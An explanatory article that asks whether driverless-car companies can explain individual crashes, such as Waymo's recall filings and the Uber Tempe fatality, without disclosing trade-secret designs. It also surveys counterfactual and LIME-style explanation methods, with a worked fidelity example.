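# Explaining what an autonomous system did without disclosing its design: outcome-level explanations and trade secrets

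## What is the difference between explaining an outcome and disclosing a design?

An autonomous system makes decisions without a person approving each one. When one of those decisions causes harm, the company behind the system could offer two kinds of information. An outcome-level explanation describes the factors that led the system to that particular result. Design transparency means disclosing how the system works in general: its source code, its model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), its training data and the company's internal documents.

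Companies have a commercial reason to keep the design secret, since much of it qualifies as a trade secret, roughly meaning information that is valuable because rivals do not have it. One proposed compromise is to require companies to explain the outcome without requiring them to disclose the design. This works only if a company can explain the outcome without revealing the design, and if the explanation is good enough for the people who need it. Driverless cars are a useful test case because their failures are physical events with a date and a place, and because US rules require manufacturers to describe safety defects in public filings.

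On May 21, 2024, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, pulled over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour. No one was hurt. The Robot Report noted that poles lined both sides of the alley and stood level with the road, not on a curb. Waymo explained the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo wrote that a collision could occur if four conditions were met together: the pole stood within the road's boundaries and the car's map showed no hard road edge in front of it; the perception system had assigned the pole "a low damage score"; the pole lay in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover; and nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have steered around anyway.

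A design disclosure about the same crash would instead include the code that computes the damage score (a term Waymo left undefined in the filing), the weights of the perception network, the images used to train that network to recognize poles, and the specifications for drawing road edges on the map. An engineer could use these to study how the system scores any object in any street, and a rival could use them to copy the method. But even with the complete design, the engineer could not tell why this car hit this pole without running the sensor recording from the alley through the software.

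Waymo's explanation leaves out why the score was low. In the field for the cause of the defect, the company entered "NR", for "not reported". The omission may not matter much to the pole's owner, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether the system also scores bollards too low.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, made the case for treating explanation and design disclosure as separate things. They were a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. One can "explain" an AI system, they point out, in the way one explains how to bake a cake, by laying out the rules without reference to any particular cake. People who ask about a decision usually want something else, the reasons for that one outcome. The group therefore defines an explanation as a "human-interpretable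 description of the process" by which a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. To be useful it should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced or settled the output, which means answering at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

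By this standard, Waymo's account of the pole crash does fairly well. It names the main factors. It also implies that changing one factor would have changed the outcome, because if all four conditions had to hold, a road edge on the map would have been enough to prevent the crash. Waymo did not quite commit itself to that, and it fixed both the map and the software. The account also suggests why the car hit this pole and not the others in the alley, which were presumably scored and mapped just as badly but were not in the path of the pullover.

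The central claim in Doshi-Velez and colleagues is that explanation is "distinct from transparency". An AI system's decision can be explained without tracing the flow of bits through the system, just as a person can explain a decision without mapping the signals in their neurons. For example, if a lender may have used race improperly, a tester can resubmit the same application with only the race changed. If the answer changes, race played a role, and the law requires no further detail, although the company may want to find out whether bad data or a bad algorithm was to blame. Because the tester can do this without seeing any code, the group thinks that requiring explanations eases the worry about trade secrets.

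The argument is more convincing for loans than for cars. A loan application has a limited number of named fields, and a tester can change one at a time. A car takes in a stream of camera, lidar and radar data (lidar measures distance by bouncing lasers off objects), with no field labeled "pole". Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede that turning such inputs into human terms is the key technical challenge, and they expect it to go best when everyone knows in advance which terms matter. They also warn that AI systems do not keep records of their decisions unless somebody designs them to, and that verifying the accuracy of those records may require some transparency. Explanation can therefore be separated from design, but not completely. Even the one-sentence account of the pole revealed to Waymo's competitors that its perception system gives objects a damage score.

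### The stages of driving software

For a car, the human terms come mostly from how engineers have traditionally divided up the task of driving. The software first detects objects in the sensor data and classifies each one, for example as a vehicle, bicycle or unknown. It then predicts where each object will move, plans the car's own path, and turns that plan into steering and braking. When each stage produces a readable output, an investigator can check the outputs in order and find the stage that went wrong.

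The Phoenix pole collision was a failure of perception, the part of the software that detects and classifies objects. In December 2023, two Waymo cars, a few minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle across two lanes. Waymo attributed both collisions to path prediction in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), explaining that the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the two trucks persistently pointed in different directions.

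A collision in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025 involved both prediction and planning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's driverless car company, was approaching a driveway as another car slowly pulled out. The other car stopped, but the Zoox software had made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that it would keep coming and had planned a path accordingly. Zoox found through simulation that the problem arose only above 40 miles per hour, and within two days it had put its driverless cars back on slower roads. This shows the value of explaining how changing a factor would change the outcome, since Zoox used that information to decide where its cars could still drive.

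Other filings explain almost nothing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers Waymo vehicles' collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA had cited seven, and Waymo supplied information on nine more. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. Those two possibilities cover everything from the sensor to the steering, so a reader can't tell what change would have prevented a crash.

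An end-to-end model replaces the separate stages with one neural network that turns sensor data into driving actions, so there may be no label or predicted path for an investigator to look up. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that in pure end-to-end systems "it's hard to understand how decision making happens". Waymo competes with companies that favor this approach, including Tesla and the British startup Wayve, so it has an interest in criticizing it. But Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has conceded much the same point. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as calling the old modular approach "so much easier to debug". Tesla gave up the modular approach anyway because writing human values into explicit code proved too difficult.

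In practice, the line between the two designs has blurred. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, also quoted by Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" properly describes a way of training, in which error signals pass back through the whole network, and that a network with separate modules can be trained this way too. Waymo trains its own modular network this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass each other learned embeddings, which are strings of numbers with no fixed human meaning. The system also produces readable objects, attributes and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

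This is easier to explain than a single opaque network. But if the part that chooses the path uses the embeddings as well as the readable objects, an explanation that mentions only the objects could be accurate and still omit some of what drove the decision.

### A ladder of disclosures

The table lists several steps between silence and full disclosure, roughly in order of how much a competitor would gain from each, with the Phoenix pole as the example.

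| Disclosure | What it would contain for the pole | Who might receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event record | Time, place, speed, sensor logs from the alley | Regulator, court, injured person |
| Outcome explanation | The four conditions under which the car could hit a pole | Injured person, court, regulator, public |
| General description of the logic | How the software gets from sensor data to a chosen path | Public, regulator |
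| Test results and safety evidence | Performance near poles before and after the update; crash rates | Regulator, auditor, public in summary |
| Code, weights and training data | The program behind the damage score and the data it learned from | Auditor, regulator or court, under a duty of confidentiality |

A company can report an incident first and explain it later. Zoox sent NHTSA a crash report five days after the Las Vegas collision and explained the collision in its recall filing on May 1.

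Companies sometimes volunteer a general description of a system's design, as Waymo did in 2025 when it published an account of its architecture. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents the account as an attempt to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets. It contains a fair amount about how the parts fit together but no code, and no one could use it to work out why a particular car acted as it did.

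The same goes for safety evidence. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, which is highly relevant to whether the cars should be on the road. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that such statistics cannot be used to assign blame or innocence for a particular decision.

A higher level of disclosure does not include the levels below it, and the right level depends on who is asking. In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) distinguish "inside" explanations, which help engineers debug a system, from "outside" explanations for everyone else. They write that after a driverless-car crash, police, insurers and the people harmed will want to know why it happened and who or what is accountable, but most existing tools serve the programmer. Model weights would be of no use to an injured cyclist, but an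 auditor who has to decide whether the company's explanation is honest might need them.

A company can also disclose only part of a design. Vogt (2022), in *Show Me Your Secrets*, argues that for intellectual property purposes an AI system is several assets, including the algorithm, the trained model and the data. A company could therefore show an auditor its training data while keeping the weights secret.

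### What counts as a trade secret

The US definition of a trade secret is in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), as amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, explicitly including programs and codes, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the second condition referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit from the information, who in this case are mostly rival developers.

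European law is very similar. Dubey (2026) observes in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave the member states their first common definition of a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people in the relevant field do not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

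The code and weights behind Waymo's damage score would very probably pass both tests, but the fact that a car hit a pole would not. The existence of the score may have been a secret until the filing became public, but it cannot be one now. Neither body of law treats reverse engineering as improper in itself, although in Europe a contract can forbid it. A company therefore has reason to worry about what a competitor could infer from an explanation, as well as what the explanation states.

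Both definitions require reasonable efforts at secrecy, but not absolute secrecy. The US statute covers misuse of a secret by someone who acquired it under a duty to keep it, which presupposes that owners share secrets in confidence. EU law goes further by preserving any rule that requires a company to disclose trade secrets to the public, or to administrative or judicial authorities, for reasons of public interest. Authorities that receive secrets this way keep any duties of confidentiality they already had. Trade secrecy can therefore justify withholding something from the public without justifying withholding it from a regulator.

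In a recent recall, the regulator received more explanation than the public did. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, braked hard and had to reverse out under remote guidance. Zoox discussed the root causes with NHTSA over the following weeks. In the public version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox stated that its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, but the space for the cause is blank.

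## What does the explanation of a driverless-car crash contain?

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

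The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash from data and a playback of the sensor recordings that Uber supplied. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software behaved. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) adds what the operator and the company did. Together, the two reports explain much more than Waymo's recall filings, so the Tempe crash is a good example of what a full explanation contains and what even a full one leaves out.

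### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, roughly 350 feet ahead. The table lists the label the software assigned to her at each point and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
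| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path; the software recognizes an emergency |
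| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path; an alert sounds |

The software never labeled the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. That alone did not have to be fatal, since a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. The problem was how the software used the labels.

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and a "goal" that depended on its label. The software generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labeled "other" no goal, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history.

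At 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, the software relabeled the woman as a vehicle, lost her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds it had recorded a few positions under the new label and predicted that she would travel up the next lane as a car would, although she was walking across the lanes. The same sequence followed when the label changed to bicycle. At 1.5 seconds she was already partly in the car's lane, but the label had gone back to "other", so the software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later that plan was no longer possible.

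Labeling the pedestrian correctly and consistently would probably have helped. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design did not allow for jaywalking. But the NTSB noted that the software could predict such a crossing from a person's motion if it kept labeling them a pedestrian. The missing goal and the unstable labels were therefore both part of the cause.

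Uber had also restricted how the software could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 g, or a jerk (how quickly the braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

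After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make a crash less severe. The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could have done that, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands.

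### When did the car have to start braking?

A timeline alone does not show which of these design choices mattered most. One way to find out is to calculate the latest moment the software could have started braking, within its own limits, and still stopped the car in time. The estimate below is the writer's, not the NTSB's.

The car was moving at about 20 meters per second. If it could brake at 7 m/s² instantly, it would stop in

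20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m.

With the jerk limit, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. During that time the car covers about 26 m and slows to about 15 m/s. It then needs another 16 m to stop, for a total of about 42 m. At 20 m/s, the car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin roughly that long before impact.

At that moment the software had classified the woman as a bicycle traveling up the next lane, out of the car's way, so it did not brake. The one-second delay began only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer stop within the limits. Braking at that point under the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to around 35. So the wrong path prediction, more than the delay, explains why the car hit her at all.

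The braking limits probably made the crash more severe. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 m to stop from its speed 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 m from the pedestrian. Braking force takes a moment to build up, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

This rough calculation leaves out any delay in the software and assumes the car had to stop completely, although slowing down might have given the woman time to walk clear.

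### Replaying the crash

The NTSB reported simulations of the crash by both Volvo and Uber. Volvo simulated what would have happened with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which makes the result look better. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also staged the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. These results are fairly good evidence that the decision to switch off Volvo's system made a difference.

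Uber replayed the crash using its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new version correctly labeled the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Uber said this version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

By then Uber had made several changes to the software:

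- It kept an object's tracking history when the label changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer held back braking in an emergency, and it would brake even if this could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- It allowed a jerk of up to 20 m/s³. By the same calculation as above, this cuts the stopping distance from about 42 m to 32 m.

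The replay is weaker evidence for the lost-history explanation than it looks, because Uber showed that its later software would have avoided this crash but not which change was responsible. The new software labeled the woman correctly from early on, so a rule for keeping her history through a change of label mattered much less. None of the four changes obviously accounts for the correct label. The NTSB mentions that Uber also changed how the software combined data from different sensors, and that the September version included other changes. One of these may have produced the correct label.

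### Why the NTSB blamed the operator and the company

The NTSB formally found that the crash probably happened because the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system, as her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not mention labels or predicted paths in that finding. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television show the whole time. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked up only about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react.

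The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It also listed Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB also named the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

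Although the software failed first, the NTSB reasoned that experimental software will inevitably misclassify things, so the developer must have other protections ready for when it does. The explanation also covers Uber's failure to adequately manage a risk it knew about. The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported people crossing in the middle of the block, and Uber trained its operators for exactly that.

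The evidence for these findings came from interviews, training programs and company records, and source code could not have revealed any of them. Disclosing the complete design would therefore have left out much of what the NTSB considered most important. However, the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

An explanation should cover the main factors, whether changing one would have changed the outcome, and why similar cases turned out differently. The NTSB's account covers most of this but is weakest on similar cases. It implies that a pedestrian near a crosswalk would have been safer, because the software would have assigned that person a goal, but nobody tested this.

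To explain this much, the NTSB had to publish a fair amount about the design. It described the number and range of the sensors, the set of labels and their associated goals, the rule for discarding history, the exact braking limits and the one-second delay. It did not publish code, model weights or training data.

### What Waymo's recall filings explain

Waymo's accounts of its own failures are much shorter, and they vary considerably in how much they explain. In six filings between February 2024 and July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause blank or entered "NR". The only explanation is in the defect description, the chronology and the repair description.

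Besides the four conditions for the utility pole collision in Phoenix, Waymo's filing with NHTSA, which covered 672 vehicles, contains a little information about the map. Waymo added hard road edges near poles so that the map would meet the company's specifications, which suggests that it had not met them before. The filing therefore partly explains why the road edge was missing, but it doesn't explain why the damage score was low.

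Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, explains the collisions with the towed pickup truck in similar detail. Waymo adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, which kept it at an angle to the tow truck. Since two cars made the same mistake, the error was probably systematic. But Waymo did not say what path the software had predicted, or why.

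Both of these accounts concern a single object. Waymo explained less when it grouped many events together. In a filing with NHTSA that covered 1,212 vehicles, it used one sentence to explain the collisions with chains and gates, of which there appear to have been 16. These collisions may well have had different causes, in which case one sentence could be accurate only by being vague.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. Failing to recognize the zone is a perception problem, while recognizing it and entering anyway is a planning problem.

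The chronology narrows this down for some of the events. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo kept the "and/or" for these events. It then restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, and began to lift the restriction on June 25. Presumably it believed by then that it had found the causes.

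Waymo did not publish them. It filed the report on June 17 and amended it on July 2, adding details of the repair but still leaving the cause blank. The updated software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority and slows down when the car may be in one. This suggests that both failures were real, though Waymo might have fixed both as a precaution.

Regulators have pressed for descriptions of repairs. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected the water and slowed down but did not stop, which rules out the most obvious explanation, a detection failure. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from places at risk of flooding, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing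 the actual remedy.

### The school bus recall

Waymo's fullest explanation concerns school buses. In the fall of 2025, some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, the software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that the stopped car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the path.

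This answers all three questions. It identifies the factors, explains why cars with the feature had not behaved this way before the release, and shows what change would have prevented the behavior. Waymo then made that change, so the software would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there were no collisions. Waymo left the cause field blank here too, so a blank field does not reliably indicate how much a company has explained.

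The update may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The update may not have fully removed the cause that Waymo had identified, or there may have been other causes that Waymo had missed. In either case, an explanation can be detailed and plausible but still incomplete.

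The June construction-zone repair had similar trouble. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven incidents between October 1 and November 9, 2026 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, though it did not yet have a final remedy. Waymo had never published the cause of the earlier incidents, so outsiders could not tell whether the repair had failed or the cars had a new problem.

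The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The software may have dropped the instruction once the officer was out of view, much as Uber's software dropped an object's history when its label changed. Just as plausibly, it may have misread a later signal.

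### Where the chain of "why" stops

Any explanation of a crash answers some "why" questions and leaves another unanswered. The table compares the Tempe account with Waymo's six filings. In the second column, "factors", "change" and "comparison" stand for the three questions that an explanation should answer.

| Event | What the account covers | Design facts revealed | Next unanswered "why" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
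| Tempe crash | Factors, change, some comparison | Sensors, labels, goals, discarded history, braking limits, one-second delay | Why did the labels keep changing? |
| Towed pickup | Factors; change and comparison by implication | Predictions could fail for a vehicle towed at an angle | Why did the software predict the wrong motion? |
| Utility pole | Factors; change and comparison by implication | Damage score; role of road edges on the map | Why was the score low? |
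| Chains and gates | Very little | Almost none | Did detection fail, or the response? |
| School buses | Factors, change, comparison | Feature for clearing the way; new prediction method | Why did the new method give the wrong answer? |
| Flooded road | Some factors | Software can detect floodwater and slow for it | Why did the car not stop? |
| Construction zones | Factors, but as alternatives | Software ranks freeway hazards against each other | Which failure happened in which case? |

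The better accounts explain what follows from a label, score or prediction, but not how the software produced it. The NTSB could explain exactly what happened each time a label changed, because Uber's engineers had chosen a rule for that. It did not explain why a woman with a bicycle registered as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again. Waymo explained what could follow from a low damage score and, in the school bus case, how the software acted on a wrong prediction. It did not explain the score or how the prediction went wrong.

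The likely reason is that these labels, scores and predictions usually come from models trained on data. An engineer can explain what a rule was for, but there may be no comparable rule behind a neural network's score, only a very large number of weights that produced it. Finding out more would mean experimenting on the model, for example by changing the pole's width or color and seeing whether the score rises.

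An explanation does not always need to go that far. Uber could stop discarding an object's history without knowing why the labels kept changing, and the repair would help with any object whose label was unstable. Likewise, a hard road edge on Waymo's map protects a pole whatever its damage score. But the road edge does not protect an object that is missing from the map, such as a post put up last week. Whether the car avoids that post may depend on the damage score, so anyone who wants to know if the car would hit it needs to know why the pole's score was low.

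An entry of "NR" could mean either that Waymo did not know the answer or that it knew and preferred not to publish it.

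## How can an explanation be produced without opening up the system?

A company that does not know why its software gave a pole a low damage score can learn a good deal without studying the model's weights. It can look at what the software recorded, or change something, run the software again, and see whether the result changes. It can then share the findings without disclosing the software. The methods below start with the one that needs the least.

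### Reading the logs

The simplest method needs only a record of what each stage of the software produced. An investigator lines up the logged labels, predicted paths and plans by time and compares them with what was on the road. For each error, the investigator asks whether the car would have behaved properly if that one output had been right. The earliest error is often not the most important. In Tempe, for example, the wrong path predictions mattered more than the first wrong label.

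This works well when engineers know what each part of the software is supposed to produce. For example, Understanding AI explains that engineers who know what objects are in a scene can check whether Waymo's sensor fusion module found them all. Waymo has automated some of this work with a model it calls the Critic, which goes through driving logs and flags problematic events.

A log shows what the software did but not necessarily why. The Tempe logs alone might not have revealed the rule for discarding an object's history. When an output comes from a trained network, the investigator has to experiment to find out why.

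### Replaying the scene with one thing changed

The most direct experiment is to recreate the crash in a simulator. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, a 2025 paper, describes a procedure in which the tester first establishes a baseline scenario, then reruns it under changed conditions, such as a different decision by the automated car, and grades each run by how close the car came to a collision. If the baseline does not reproduce the real crash, the simulation has left out something that mattered, and the reruns will not explain much.

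What a tester should change in a replay depends on the question. Uber replayed the Tempe crash with newer software, which tests whether the update fixed the problem. To explain what the original software did, the tester should keep that software and change the scene. For the Phoenix pole, Waymo could add a hard road edge to the map in one run and make the pole somewhat wider in another. If the car avoided the pole only with the road edge added, Waymo would know that the missing edge was decisive and that a somewhat wider pole would not have helped.

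However, a recording is only valid while the simulated car does what the real car did. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier, its cameras should see the street from positions that the real car never occupied at those moments, and other drivers might react differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) addresses the camera problem. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, to predict the video that the front camera would have recorded if the car had, for example, braked early. The prediction is based on the complete original video and the car's actual path. The paper lists incident analysis and liability assessment among the uses, and emphasizes that the prediction has to be about the episode that actually happened, not just any plausible one.

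The big developers already have many of the tools needed. Waymo's simulator can generate synthetic camera and lidar data and change the weather in a real scene. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* describes a neural simulator in which Tesla's engineers test new driving models. However, a generated street is partly inferred rather than recorded, so an explanation based on one should include how well the baseline simulation matched the real crash.

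### Removing objects one at a time

To replay a crash with one thing changed, someone has to guess what to change. A more systematic method is to try changing each object in the scene.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests PlanT 2.0, a planning model that receives the scene as a list of objects, in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers remove each object in turn, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the driving changes. They use the results to check a popular shortcut, judging an object's importance by the model's attention weights (internal numbers that govern how much the model draws on each input).

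Removing a single object can give the wrong answer when either of two objects would have been enough to cause the behavior. Suppose a car stops because two parked vehicles block its lane, one behind the other. If the tester removes either one, the car still has to stop, perhaps in a slightly different place, so neither vehicle seems to matter much. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty scene and adding one object at a time. It scores each object by the average distance between the car's planned positions with and without it.

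Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, since it misses objects that matter only in combination. For example, the towed pickup that Waymo's cars hit might have caused no trouble without the tow truck. It is safer to use both methods, and to test combinations where possible. Ten objects have 1,024 combinations, which is a lot to simulate but not too much for one serious crash.

All of this assumes that the scene comes as a list of objects. If the perception software missed an object, it is not on the list, and removing the others will not reveal it.

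### Fitting a simple model around one decision

For raw images, a well-known alternative is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. The idea is that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the neighborhood of one case. LIME fits a simple model to that neighborhood and presents the simple model as the explanation. For an image, it works like this:

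1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies, and gray out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Pick the few patches that best account for the scores, and fit a linear model with one coefficient per patch.

A large positive coefficient means that the patch pushed the classifier toward its label. In symbols, if f is the classifier and g the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

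Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of patches it kept. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting the number of patches. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighborhood.

LIME explains a classifier's predictions by running it, without access to its internals, and can expose bad reasoning that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. The classifier was right 94 percent of the time on posts it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism category.

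The method has limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image will explain the label, because the color is everywhere. The model may also be too irregular for a linear fit, even close to the case. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about proving cryptographically that a company ran LIME correctly, describes another problem. When a case is far from the boundary between two labels, all its neighbors get the same label and the explanation is empty. One remedy is to find the nearest point with a different label and run LIME there.

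### Measuring fidelity

Doshi-Velez and colleagues make it possible to measure how closely the simple model matches the real one by treating the explanation system as separate from the AI system. The AI system takes an input and makes a prediction. The explanation system takes the same input and produces a human-readable rule, which also makes a prediction. The explanation is faithful if the two predictions match, both on the case at hand and on slightly changed versions of it. Fidelity is the share of tested cases on which they match, and a tester can list the exceptions.

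The group sees two advantages for regulation. A regulator could require explanations for a certain proportion of decisions, or only in some contexts, so that the AI system could use more complex logic in the few cases that need it. Separate companies could specialize in explanation.

An invented example shows how the measurement works. Suppose a classifier decides whether something is an obstacle from its width in centimeters, its contrast with the background in percent, and the number of lidar points that land on it. It labels anything with a score of at least 100 an obstacle. Its secret formula is

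score = width × contrast / 10 + lidar points.

A pole 20 cm wide, with 30 percent contrast and 30 lidar points, scores 90, so the car ignores it. A tester who can run the classifier but not see the formula tries eight variations, moving the width up or down by 5, the contrast by 10 and the lidar points by 8, in every combination. All eight are equally far from the original, so they get equal weight. The linear model that fits them best is

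score ≈ 90 + 3 × (width − 20) + 2 × (contrast − 30) + 1 × (lidar points − 30).

| Width | Contrast | Lidar points | Real score | Explanation's score | Same label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| 15 | 20 | 22 | 52 | 47 | Yes |
| 15 | 20 | 38 | 68 | 63 | Yes |
| 15 | 40 | 22 | 82 | 87 | Yes |
| 15 | 40 | 38 | 98 | 103 | No |
| 25 | 20 | 22 | 72 | 77 | Yes |
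| 25 | 20 | 38 | 88 | 93 | Yes |
| 25 | 40 | 22 | 122 | 117 | Yes |
| 25 | 40 | 38 | 138 | 133 | Yes |

The labels match in eight of the nine cases, so the fidelity is 89 percent. The exception is a narrow pole with high contrast. The real formula multiplies width by contrast, so extra contrast helps a narrow pole less than it does in the linear model.

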